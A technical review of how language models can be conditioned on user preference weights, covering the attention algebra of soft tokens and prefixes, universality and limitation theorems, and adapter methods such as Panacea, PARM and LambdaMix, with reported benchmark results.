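Some users can't say which weights they want, but their choices between answers contain information about it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, learn soft tokens for each user from such choices. Their simplest version adds a personal offset to a block shared by everyone:

P(u) = P₀ + O(u),

where u is the user. A new user gets the shared block P₀. Another version blends K learned blocks, like a codebook, but training finds each user's coefficients directly and they don't correspond to named rewards. The language model trains together with the soft tokens. Half of the DPO loss uses the user's own block and half uses the shared one.

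Li and colleagues first tested the personal offsets on summaries of Reddit posts, with ten annotators. They relabelled the data so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three, although no training example was empty. An empty summary is the logical extreme of always preferring the shorter one. The tokens clearly separated the two groups, but users who like short summaries are unlikely to want empty ones.

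In another test, six simulated users each had one preference, such as concise or unfriendly answers. GPT-4 preferred the personalised model's answers to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO about 91% of the time. The personalised model also won 70% of comparisons with a model that had the user's preference written in its prompt. The prompted model had no training on the preference data, so this result doesn't show that soft tokens convey preferences better than text does.

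The largest test used conversations from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The personalised model won 62% of comparisons with ordinary DPO when K = 10 and 66% when K = 100. The version with personal offsets won 64%. The personalised and DPO models both received written information about the user, so the gain should come from preferences that the text left out. But the test had only 76 cases, and a tie counted as a win for both sides, so the differences between versions are too small to rank them. The win rates also don't measure how answers would change if someone gradually moved one user's coefficients towards another's.

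*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) instead represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards and estimates the weights from about ten responses. In a human evaluation, the resulting answers won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers. These weights are closer to w than the coefficients of Li and colleagues, because each one multiplies a reward. A model trained on the same base rewards could receive the estimated weights through any of the conditioning mechanisms, after rescaling if necessary.

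## What soft tokens can and cannot make a model do

Soft tokens act only through attention, so their power depends on how a few extra keys and values can change its output. Much of this follows from a few lines of algebra.

### The effect on one attention head

An attention head handles one position at a time. Suppose the query at that position matches ordinary token j with a score of sⱼ, and the token has the value vⱼ. The head turns the scores into shares,

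Aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/C, with C = exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ),

and its output is t = A₁v₁ + … + Aₙvₙ. Soft tokens in front of the prompt add their own exponentials, which sum to P, so the denominator grows from C to C + P. Together the soft tokens take the share

a = P/(C + P),

and ordinary token j keeps exp(sⱼ)/(C + P), which equals (1 − a)Aⱼ. The head's output becomes

(1 − a)t + au,

where u is a weighted average of the soft tokens' values.

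Within a layer, soft tokens can draw attention away from the prompt but can't change how the remaining attention is divided among the prompt's words. For example, suppose a query gives three words 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. If soft tokens take 20%, the words' shares fall to 48%, 24% and 8%, and the first word still gets twice as much as the second. That ratio depends only on the difference between the two words' attention scores, s₁ − s₂, and the soft tokens affect neither score.

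*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derived this result for prefixes and confirmed it in the first layer of Meta's LLaMA model. It also applies to soft tokens, because every block of soft tokens has an equivalent prefix. The reverse isn't true, because a prefix can set the keys and values of each layer freely, while the model computes those of soft tokens from the tokens themselves. The difference matters in practice, since *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) found that performance dropped significantly when only the input embeddings were trained.

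With a single soft token, u is the same vector for every prompt, and the prompt affects only how far the output moves towards it. Several soft tokens could make u vary with the prompt, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly do this. The attention on each prefix position stayed nearly constant across inputs. They suggest that each learned vector must meet two competing requirements, since its key has to attract attention and its value has to move the output in a useful direction.

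### How long prompts dilute soft tokens

The soft tokens' share of attention, a, depends on the number of ordinary tokens. With eight soft tokens, 500 prompt tokens and equal scores, a is 8/508, or 1.6%. For a share of 50%, each soft token's score must exceed the prompt tokens' scores by log(500/8), or about 4.1. With 5,000 prompt tokens, the difference must be about 6.4.

The model's own answer also draws attention away from the soft tokens. If the soft tokens start with half of the attention and keep the same advantage of 4.1, their share falls to a third once the model has written 500 tokens. The model could then follow the preference weights w less closely towards the end of an answer than at the start. Real scores vary between heads and positions, so the soft tokens may keep much more of the attention in some heads.

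A small share also weakens the training signal. If u changes, the head's output changes by only a times as much. Slightly raising the soft tokens' scores changes the output in proportion to a(1 − a)(u − t), which is also small when a is 1.6%. This could be one reason soft tokens learn slowly, although optimisers that rescale gradients may partly compensate.

### Attention in later layers

Relative attention within a layer is fixed only for a given set of input vectors. The first layer mixes u into every position, so the second layer receives different vectors and computes different attention scores.

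Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Write S(x, y) for the score between a query made from x and a key made from y. With one soft token, the second layer's score between positions i and j changes from S(tᵢ, tⱼ) to

(1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)S(tᵢ, tⱼ) + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ)S(u, tⱼ) + (1 − aᵢ)aⱼS(tᵢ, u) + aᵢaⱼS(u, u).

The term S(u, tⱼ) can be large for one word and small for another, so it can change which word gets more attention. Suppose two words originally score 2 and 1, so the first gets 2.7 times as much attention as the second. Suppose also that every a is 0.2, and that S(u, tⱼ) is 0 for the first word and 10 for the second. Leaving out the terms that are the same for both, the new scores are 0.64 × 2 = 1.28 and 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 10 = 2.24. The second word now gets 2.6 times as much attention as the first.

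However, none of the new terms compares tᵢ with tⱼ. In this simplified model, a soft token could make many positions attend more to words about money, but it couldn't make a head match each pronoun with its noun. Changing the attention parameters can do that because it changes S itself.

### Selecting a skill and learning a new one

Petrov and colleagues tested what this means for learning. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. When they then tried to make it sort in descending order, updating all the parameters gave 85% accuracy, while training a prefix of length one gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to small digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

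Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the skill. Another small model learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Since the input didn't specify the task, the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. The hidden states at the last input position, which had not indicated the task before, now formed a separate cluster for each prefix.

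A prefix could also make a model combine skills it had already learned. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of length ten reached 93% accuracy on sorting the digits and then adding one, a combination the model had not been trained on. Accuracy was only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a four-layer model, a low-rank adapter reached 92% accuracy on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

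These are toy models, and Petrov and colleagues say the results may not extend to large ones. They also softened their main claim. In the first version's abstract, from October 2023, they called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but in the April 2024 revision they changed this to "potentially less expressive".

Balancing two preferences looks more like selecting a skill than learning one, because the optimal policy for weights w only reweights answers that the starting model could already write. Petrov and colleagues similarly argue that if an adversarial prompt can bring out harmful behaviour, safety training has probably hidden that behaviour without removing it. A frozen model might therefore be able to give both the helpful and the cautious answer. But the four-task experiment tested a choice between separate tasks, not whether a prefix can set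 the model 70% of the way between two behaviours.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding more soft tokens doesn't always help. For a single-layer transformer that meets certain conditions, the paper constructs two training examples that no prompt, however long, can make the model reproduce. The conditions mainly prevent the feed-forward part from turning many different attention outputs into the same answer.

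The two examples end with the same token, so the query at that position is the same in both. The soft tokens then contribute the same vector u in both, although its share can differ. Suppose the head's original outputs are t₁ and t₂, and the right answers require it to produce d₁ and d₂. The prompt has to satisfy

(1 − a₁)t₁ + a₁u = d₁ and (1 − a₂)t₂ + a₂u = d₂.

If t₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) and d₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), the equation for the first example requires u to have a positive first entry and zeros in the second and fourth. If t₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1) and d₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), the equation for the second example requires a positive second entry and a zero in the first. No u satisfies both equations, however many soft tokens produce it.

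In experiments with such examples, the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length. Updating the feed-forward part or giving it a small low-rank adapter reduced the error to almost zero. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also prove that a single-layer model needs at least n soft tokens for some sets of n examples, where n is smaller than the width of the token vectors.

Chat prompts often end with the same marker, which tells the model to start its answer. In the first layer, soft tokens therefore push that position in much the same direction for a question about phishing as for one about cooking. In later layers, the position already carries information about the question, so its query differs and the argument no longer applies directly. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues have a result for several layers, but it requires that when the input to an attention or feed-forward part changes,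 what that part adds to the hidden states changes by less. A model that meets this condition can't map two different inputs to the same output, and a prompt can't change this unless its vectors grow large enough to break the condition. In LLaMA 7B, they found that the overall size of the soft tokens kept growing during training until the loss levelled off.

### A predictor trained on coins

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence that a model trained on many tasks uses to infer which task it is facing. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a coin whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor for this data gives the next flip a probability of heads of (h + 1)/(n + 2).

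One could adapt this predictor to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time by putting 20 heads and 80 tails before the real flips. Its first prediction for heads would be 21/102, or about 21%. Now suppose the new task uses one of two equally likely coins, with 20% and 80% chances of heads. The ideal predictor starts at 50% and quickly settles on one of the coins.

| Predictor | At the start | After 10 heads | After 30 heads and 20 tails |
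|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the two coins | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Trained on all coins, no prefix | 50% | 92% | 60% |
| With 2 heads and 2 tails in front | 50% | 81% | 59% |
| With 50 heads and 50 tails in front | 50% | 54% | 53% |

No sequence of flips makes the predictor correct throughout, because flips can concentrate its distribution over the coin's bias around one value but cannot restrict it to two distant values.

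Soft tokens don't have to represent possible flips, so they can put the network into states that no real sequence produces. For the single 20% coin, six soft tokens gave optimal predictions and beat the best sequence of six flips. After one head and five tails, for instance, the ideal predictor starts with a 25% chance of heads rather than 20%. But soft tokens couldn't make the network optimal for the two-coin mixture, while training its parameters could. The networks were tiny, and Genewein and colleagues say the limits of soft tokens outside their theory are unclear.

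The mixture result is probably less of a problem for preference weights than it first appears. A user who asks for equal weights usually wants one compromise, more like a single coin with an intermediate bias. The two-coin task is closer to serving someone who wants either very helpful or very cautious answers but hasn't said which. A soft token would then have to keep both possibilities open until the conversation showed which one the user wanted, and a frozen model may not be able to do this.

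### Universal approximation

Other theorems seem to show the opposite. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a single attention head with fixed parameters can approximate any continuous function on unit vectors if it gets the right prefix.

The prefix works as a lookup table. Each prefix vector stores a point pₖ and the value f(pₖ) that the target function f should have there. The parameters make each input x attend only to the prefix, and the output is

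[Σ exp(λ x·pₖ) f(pₖ)] / [Σ exp(λ x·pₖ)],

where both sums run over the prefix and λ controls how strongly the nearest points dominate. Suppose x has a dot product of 1 with one stored point and 0.5 with the only other one. At λ = 2, the nearer point gets 73% of the weight, and at λ = 10 it gets over 99%. More stored points and a larger λ make the approximation more accurate.

Approximating a function this way might require an enormous prefix. The proof covers inputs with nine or more dimensions. For nine dimensions, the prefix length it guarantees to be sufficient grows as the error to the power of −378, so halving the error multiplies that length by more than 10¹¹³. This is an upper bound, so a shorter prefix might be enough. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), extends the construction to functions of whole sequences using only three attention layers.

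Petrov's thesis contains both the limitation and the universality result. He set out to prove that prompting is fundamentally limited, and writes that he eventually proved himself wrong. The results are compatible because the universal head doesn't need to change how input tokens attend to one another. It retrieves each input's answer from the prefix, and fixed parameters in other layers combine information across the sequence.

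In the sorting experiment, training on another task had already fixed the model's parameters, whereas Petrov and colleagues chose the parameters specifically for their universality proof. They do not show whether ordinary training produces a model with the same universality. Their construction also needs to make input vectors arbitrarily long, which is difficult in real models because every layer rescales its vectors.

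Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also prove a universality theorem, but their transformer in effect stores every possible function, up to a chosen precision, and the prompt determines which one it computes. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function, given a suitable prompt.

The model's parameters don't have to be specially chosen. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that with a suitable soft prompt, one attention layer with random, untrained parameters can approximate any function that meets a mild smoothness condition. The prompt may need to be long or have large vectors, with a trade-off between its length, the size of its vectors and the model's width. This weakens the case for blaming every failure of prompting on the parameters alone. But the proof shows only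 that a suitable prompt exists for one layer, and doesn't imply that training would find one for a deep language model.

Soft tokens can also select among many more behaviours than words can. With a vocabulary of three words, there are 27 ways to assign a one-word answer to each one-word question. An ordinary token in front of the question can select at most three of them, but Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which one soft token can select any of the 27. In a real model, LLaMA 7B, they tried each of the 32,000 vocabulary items as a prompt and got 24,426 different completions. In a non-exhaustive search over single soft tokens, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions. For preference weights, the number of possible outputs matters less than whether they change in a sensible order as w changes.

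### A dispute about large models

Prefixes often do worse than low-rank adapters in current language models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputes the usual explanation, which is that prefixes can't change attention patterns. In its experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of large models substantially and still performed badly. Longer prefixes changed the patterns more.

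They blame the formula (1 − a)t + au instead. A prefix gains influence only by taking it away from the prompt. If the prefix is long, the model can lose sight of what the user asked. If the prompt is long, the prefix has little effect. Their own method, PrefixMemory-Tuning, removes this competition by computing

t + φ(q)M,

where q is the query, φ is a fixed nonlinear function and M is a trainable matrix. The original attention output t keeps its full weight, and the added term doesn't shrink as the prompt gets longer.

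In tests with few training examples, PrefixMemory-Tuning scored an average of 29.4 points higher than ordinary prefixes and 8.1 points higher than low-rank adapters across six settings. The gain may not come entirely from removing the competition, because the method also replaces the prefix with a more flexible matrix. Testing a version that keeps the original prefix but gives it a fixed share would separate the effects of the two changes.

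The disagreement with Petrov and colleagues is also narrower than it sounds, since their own derivation shows that attention can change from the second layer onwards. Wang, Chen and colleagues add evidence that changing attention isn't enough for good performance. Their explanation also suggests that adding more soft tokens to make a model follow w could make it attend less to the question.

### Comparing the routes for preference weights

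Under output-layer conditioning, the log-odds between two next tokens change linearly with w when the text so far is fixed. Soft tokens avoid this limit even with one layer and the simplest encoder. Suppose that, as w₂ increases, a linear encoder raises a single soft token's score relative to log C, where C is the ordinary tokens' total, and lowers one entry of its value from 1 to 0. If t is zero in that entry, the output there is the soft token's share of attention multiplied by the value.

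| w₂ | Relative score | Share a | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 0 |

The output rises and then falls. If the log-odds of token B over token A equal 20 times this output, minus 2, they go from −1.6 to 3 and then to −2. The model therefore prefers B only when the weights are close to equal, a pattern that output-layer conditioning couldn't produce in the three-answer example. A real model also rescales its vectors during the computation, which changes the numbers but doesn't make the output linear in the weights.

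Attention conditioning can produce such patterns too, because its scores contain products of the preference weights. It differs from soft tokens mainly in how w can interact with the prompt. Suppose a user asks for a detailed explanation of phishing emails for a staff training course. The model might respond better if it attended more to "phishing" when harmlessness has more weight, and more to "training course" when helpfulness does. Attention conditioning can change the relative attention on these phrases in the first layer, while soft tokens can do so only from the second layer on, by changing the vectors that enter it.

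| | Soft tokens | Attention conditioning | Output-layer conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative attention within the prompt, first layer | Same at every w | Can change with w | Same at every w |
| Relative attention within the prompt, later layers | Can change indirectly | Can change directly | Same at every w |
| Log-odds of next tokens in a fixed context | Can curve | Can curve | Straight line |
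| Direct competition with prompt tokens | Yes | No | No |

If a multilayer encoder computes the soft tokens, they can vary more freely with w than plain attention conditioning can. Plain attention conditioning always averages the same copies in the proportions w₁ and w₂, although a learned gate could relax this. A developer who expects one value of w to need quite different behaviour from nearby values might therefore prefer soft tokens. Attention conditioning seems better suited to cases where the right response to w depends on fine details of the prompt.

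Soft tokens also have far fewer adjustable values than attention conditioning. In a model of width 4,096, 20 soft tokens contain 81,920 values, while the four square matrices in a single attention layer contain about 67 million. Attention conditioning can learn a separate version of each matrix for every reward. Steering may require only a few of these parameters, but they allow changes that depend on each token's content.

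### What joint training removes

In the first layer, relative attention among prompt tokens is the same at every w, even when the language model is trained along with the soft tokens. This is because the algebra of one attention head holds for any parameters. Training can still improve the attention pattern that all values of w share.

Training the model's own parameters removes the limit on new skills, because the parameters can learn whatever the soft tokens would need to select. The examples of Wang, Chauhan and colleagues no longer apply either, because they are built for a particular set of fixed parameters. A network trained on both single coins and the two-coin mixture could learn to treat a soft token as a signal for which kind of task to expect.

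A long prompt still draws attention away from soft tokens, but a trainable model can learn to favour the soft tokens. Suppose an early head scores eight soft tokens 8.7 higher than 500 ordinary ones. It then gives the soft tokens 99% of its attention, so its output at every position is almost entirely u(w), a vector that depends on the preference weights w. The model adds this vector to the position's own hidden state, so the feed-forward part that follows receives both the content and w. A classic result from 1989 shows that a feed-forward network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, so it could respond to the same w differently for different content.

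The limits on frozen models therefore aren't a good reason to expect soft tokens to fail when the model is trained jointly with them. One or two attention heads can carry the preference weights while the others continue to attend to the prompt, which also avoids much of the trade-off that Wang, Chen and colleagues describe. But joint training isn't guaranteed to find this solution. Golan and colleagues trained their image generator jointly with its soft tokens, and it still tended to collapse towards one reward.

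Varying the length of the prompt would help to show whether dilution narrows a language model's span. If it does, adding irrelevant text to the prompt should shrink the span of a model with soft tokens more than that of a model with attention conditioning, and the soft tokens' share of attention should fall too. If the span is narrow even for short prompts, the cause is more likely to be the rewards, the encoder or the training.

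## Low-rank adapters mixed or generated from the weights

Attention conditioning stores a copy of the attention parameters for every reward, while soft tokens don't change the parameters at all. A low-rank adapter changes the parameters but is only a small fraction of the size of a full copy.

The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + cBA,

where A has r rows, B has r columns and c is a fixed scale. A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and B spreads those numbers over the layer's output. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank r = 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B usually starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. A plain adapter is the same at every setting of the preference weights w, but there are several ways to make it depend on them.

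### One adapter per reward

The simplest way is to keep one adapter for each reward and mix them:

W(w) = W₀ + c(w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂).

*Pareto Low-Rank Adapters* (Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret, 2024) proposed this method, called PaLoRA, and tested it on image and robotics data. The same w mixes the adapters and weights the training losses. As with full-size copies, an adapter learns most from the values of w that favour its objective. W₀ contributes equally at every w, so if the designer trains it too, it can learn features that all the objectives need.

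Random draws of w can make this training unstable. Consecutive draws may both give little weight to the same objective, or they may come from opposite extremes and pull the network in different directions. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore use a fixed schedule of evenly spaced settings. They raise each weight to a power that grows during training and rescale the results to sum to one, so training starts with balanced mixtures and moves towards the extremes. The setting (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.5, 0.5) at power 0, (0.75, 0.25) at power 0.5 and (0.99, 0.01) at power 2. In their tests, random draws could reach a high hypervolume but often left many settings dominated by others, while the schedule spread the outcomes better.

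In one test, a network had to label objects and estimate depth in street photographs. PaLoRA did slightly better than a method that keeps a full copy of the network for each task, while adding 4.2% to the network's parameters instead of 100%. COSMOS, a 2021 method that feeds the preference weights into the network along with the image, labelled objects nearly as well as PaLoRA (69.8 against 71.1), but its depth error was almost four times as large. This favours mixing parameters over conditioning the input, though a language model may make better use of an extra input than an image network does.

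Developers can also train the adapters separately and merge them later, but then no adapter learns in combination with the others. *MapReduce LoRA* (Chen et al.) partly addresses this by merging the adapters, training a new set from the merged model, and repeating the cycle.

### Preference weights as singular values

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, use a single adapter and let w set the strength of some of its parts. Their design borrows from singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ. Here v is a direction in the layer's input, u is a direction in its output, and the singular value σ sets how strongly the first drives the second. With two rewards, the adapter adds

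σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ + s(w₁u₉v₉ᵀ + w₂u₁₀v₁₀ᵀ).

The adapter's first eight terms are the same for all preference weights w. Each of the last two terms corresponds to one reward and uses that reward's weight as its singular value.

The model learns a separate scale s for each weight matrix. Zhong and colleagues found that the shared singular values were mostly between 0.00001 and 0.01, so an unscaled preference weight of 0.7 would overwhelm them. Fixed scales from 1 down to 0.00001 all gave much worse fronts than the learned scales.

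Panacea's main test was balancing helpfulness against harmlessness in seven-billion-parameter Llama models. With reinforcement learning, its hypervolume on the first Llama model was 915, compared with 517 for Rewarded Soups. Its Pareto front was also better than that of eleven models trained separately, one per setting. With DPO, the two methods were almost level on a measure of how accurately the models ranked existing answers, with 0.322 for Panacea and 0.319 for Rewarded Soups.

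Zhong and colleagues also trained Panacea on up to ten objectives, including humour, formality and creativity, which is more than most methods have attempted. They tested the ten-objective model at 715 weight settings, and its hypervolume was 0.12, against 0.01 for Rewarded Soups. These scores measure how well the models predicted sample answers with each quality, so they don't show how ten competing weights would affect newly written text.

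Another experiment varied where the adapters were placed. Adapting only the attention parts, only the feed-forward parts or only the first ten layers worked about as well as adapting everything, but adapting only the last ten layers did worse. This fits the poor results of output-layer conditioning, since late changes leave the model less computation in which to use w. The feed-forward result also suggests that attention isn't the only good place to condition a model.

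Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front if the adapted model can reach the best policy at every w. They consider this assumption easy to satisfy. But they are largely assuming that one direction per reward in each matrix gives enough control, and a designer would want to know whether it does.

### A small matrix between shared factors

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, put a small matrix M between the two factors of the adapter:

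W(w) = W₀ + c(B₁M₁A₁ + B₂M₂(w)A₂).

In their experiments, M₁ and M₂ are 4-by-4 matrices. M₁ is the same for all preference weights w, while a linear layer computes the 16 entries of M₂ from w. For a weight matrix of width 4,096, this adapter has 65,584 parameters, 48 more than a plain adapter of rank 8.

Panacea is a special case in which the small matrix is diagonal and w sets only one entry per reward. With a full matrix, w can also change which input direction maps to which output direction. Lin and colleagues prove that BMA can combine r² independent matrices, while BA combines only r, and conclude that BMA is more expressive. For any single w, however, BM has the same shape as B, so a plain adapter could represent the same update. The advantage is that the adapter can vary with w in more ways while B and A stay fixed.

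PARM places this adapter in a reward model that guides a frozen language model. At each step, the chance of a next token t after the text c is proportional to

π_base(t | c) × π_w(t | c)^(1/β),

where π_base is the frozen model, π_w is the reward model conditioned on w, and β sets how strongly it guides. Suppose the frozen model gives "Sure" 60% and "Sorry" 40%, while the reward model gives them 20% and 80%. With β = 1, the combined chances are 27% and 73%.

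An earlier method, GenARM, trains one such reward model per objective and adds their log-probabilities, weighted by w. In a fixed context, the log-odds between tokens therefore change linearly with w, as in output-layer conditioning. PARM avoids this restriction because w enters the reward model's attention layers.

Lin and colleagues trained both methods on PKU-SafeRLHF and used them to guide Alpaca 7B. PARM's hypervolume was 113.4, against 99.3 for GenARM and 69.8 for Rewarded Soups. The 7B reward model also guided a frozen Alpaca 65B, where PARM scored 121.7 and GenARM 114.8. In a test with three objectives, a 1.1B reward model guided Llama 2 7B, and PARM's lead was much larger, with 82.1 against 44.4.

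They also compared different adapters of similar size within PARM. The mean inner product in the table is w·R averaged over the settings tested, so high scores on the objectives the user cares about most raise it the most.

| Adapter | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Panacea's form | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| An 8 by 8 matrix that depends on w | 104.42 | 2.38 |
| A shared 4 by 4 matrix and one that depends on w | 113.38 | 2.59 |

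The full matrix brought most of the gain in the inner product, and adding a shared part brought most of the gain in hypervolume. Letting w control more of the adapter is therefore not enough, because the model also needs the shared part to learn improvements that help at every setting of w.

These results aren't comparable with Ren and colleagues' soft-token results on the same model and dataset, because those are losses on existing answers rather than scores for new ones. A fairly simple comparison would run both mechanisms with the same loss and scoring.

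When a user asked how to commit insurance fraud, the guided Alpaca model listed methods when all the weight was on helpfulness, recommended accurate and well-documented claims when the weights were equal, and told the user not to break the law when all the weight was on harmlessness. Users can also use such a control to lower the weight on harmlessness, so Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings and restrict them where necessary.

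### How far the extremes can differ

All these adapters change linearly with w. Because the weights sum to one, each adapted matrix is an average of its values at the two extremes:

W(w) = w₁W(1, 0) + w₂W(0, 1).

Attention conditioning uses the same formula with full-size matrices. The adapters vary in how far W(1, 0) can be from W(0, 1). The rank of W(1, 0) − W(0, 1) is the number of independent directions in which the two matrices can differ.

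| Method | Shared part of the adapter | Part that depends on w | Largest rank of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rank-8 adapter per reward | None | Both adapters | 16 |
| Panacea | Eight directions | One direction per reward | 2 |
| PARM | A 4 by 4 matrix | Another 4 by 4 matrix | 4 |

A low rank may still be enough, because the adapters change many matrices and their effects build up from layer to layer. The rank also doesn't account for training, which can leave a mechanism's flexibility unused.

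### Generating adapters with a hypernetwork

PARM's linear layer is a very small hypernetwork, since it outputs some of the reward model's parameters. A larger hypernetwork could generate the whole adapter. In *Parametric Skills* (2026), a text encoder turns a skill's description into a vector, and a hypernetwork turns that vector into the matrices A and B for each layer. The language model stays frozen, while gradients pass through the generated adapters to train the hypernetwork. To condition on preferences, a designer could replace the skill's vector with w.

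The main difficulty is the number of parameters the hypernetwork must generate. *SHINE* (2026) notes that even low-rank adapters for every layer place a heavy burden on it. A rank-8 adapter for Alpaca 7B has nearly 20 million parameters, and Zhong and colleagues rejected generating them all from w because they expected training to be difficult and unstable. A last layer mapping 128 hidden units to a separate output for each adapter parameter would alone need about 2.6 billion parameters.

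Sharing one hypernetwork across all layers can make it much smaller. Text-to-LoRA (2025) does this, according to *LatentSkill* (2026), by giving the network an input that specifies which layer to generate an adapter for. *Zhyper* (2025) generates only an r by r matrix inside each adapter, much as PARM does, but conditions it on a task or a culture.

In robotics, *MO-Playground* (2026) does generate parameters from preference weights. Its hypernetwork computes all the parameters of a robot's control policy as

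θ(w) = Hf(w) + b,

where f is a nonlinear function that turns w into a list of features, and H and b are learned. If f simply returned w, this would be ordinary averaging. With a nonlinear f, the parameters at equal weights no longer have to lie halfway between the extremes. The gating network in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* gives a language model similar freedom, but for a risk level instead of preference weights.

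Other hypernetworks for language models take different kinds of input. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) generates adapters for chosen subsets of safety policies, so the input selects which policies apply but doesn't weight them against each other. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) generates adapters from a user's context, and these had the best or nearly the best word overlap with reference texts in almost every test.

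Generated adapters may also be too similar to each other. *Latent Merger* (2026) compared adapters generated from documents with adapters trained directly on them. The generated adapters concentrated their changes in fewer directions and were more closely aligned with each other, even after rescaling to equal size. If the same happened with preference weights, the adapters for helpfulness and harmlessness would share much of their effect, and changing w might affect the model less. The similarity could also make the model change more smoothly between settings.

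### LambdaMix on four language models

In LambdaMix, Karouzos and Aletras apply PaLoRA's mixture to reinforcement learning in language models. They freeze the language model and train one rank-8 adapter per reward, mainly in the attention layers. The mixed model generates eight answers to each prompt, and the training method, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the others.

Training follows a version of PaLoRA's schedule, with 500 updates that cycle through four settings: each extreme, equal weights and one random setting. All four start at equal weights, but by update 30 the one moving towards (1, 0) has reached about (0.975, 0.025). So for most of training, the model trains near the extremes, at equal weights and along one other path. Karouzos and Aletras then test it at eleven evenly spaced settings, so good results between the trained settings are evidence that mixing adapters generalises.

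They used four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. One task balanced helpfulness against harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, and another combined school maths problems with instructions about the answer's format, length or wording. In a third task, the two largest models rewrote comments to remove clues to details such as the writer's age or occupation, while keeping as much of the wording as possible.

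The comparison included text conditioning, Panacea and HoE, a method from *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025). HoE turns separately trained models into adapters and adds merged adapters for particular balances. In this experiment, HoE used one adapter for each extreme, one for the midpoint, and a trained router to choose between them.

| Task and model | Untrained | Text | Panacea | HoE | LambdaMix |
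|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Olmo 3 7B | 0.3669 | 0.4402 | 0.3733 | 0.7844 | 0.7625 |
| Safety, Qwen3-4B | 0.6204 | 0.7466 | 0.6328 | 0.7580 | 0.7913 |
| Safety, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.6850 | 0.7760 | 0.6906 | 0.7602 | 0.8735 |
| Safety, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.6972 | 0.7962 | 0.7070 | 0.7657 | 0.8547 |
| Maths, Olmo 3 7B | 0.1169 | 0.4039 | 0.1549 | 0.5581 | 0.5291 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 0.4896 | 0.5335 | 0.5423 | 0.5812 | 0.6558 |
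| Maths, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4657 | 0.5217 | 0.4833 | 0.6862 | 0.8099 |
| Maths, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.4788 | 0.5722 | 0.4968 | 0.8233 | 0.8895 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3421 | 0.3318 | 0.3947 | 0.4293 | 0.3858 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.3414 | 0.3529 | 0.3679 | 0.3681 | 0.4464 |

The figures are all hypervolumes, and "safety" means helpfulness against harmlessness. LambdaMix beat text conditioning in every row. It was also more steerable. On the safety task, its helpfulness span was 1.93 on Qwen3.5-9B, against 0.30 for text conditioning. On the other three models, LambdaMix's spans ranged from 0.79 to 3.74, while text conditioning's stayed below 0.5. On Qwen3.5-9B, ten of LambdaMix's eleven settings were on its own Pareto front, and only one step in the weights moved helpfulness in the wrong direction.

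The exception was Olmo 3 7B, where HoE beat LambdaMix on both tasks and had a wider helpfulness span (6.11 against 3.74). The untrained Olmo model scored much lower than the Qwen models, so it had more to learn, and HoE's separate training stages may have helped. This explanation is hard to confirm with only one model of this kind.

LambdaMix also did poorly on rewriting with Qwen3.5-9B, where both Panacea and HoE beat it. When Karouzos and Aletras stopped standardising each reward within its group of answers, LambdaMix's hypervolume on rewriting rose to 0.4378, the highest of any method, but its hypervolume fell on all four safety tests. The rewriting test used only 111 comments, so one comment changes the score for removing clues by 0.009. Text conditioning's score varied by only one comment in total, while the score of LambdaMix without standardisation varied by 13.

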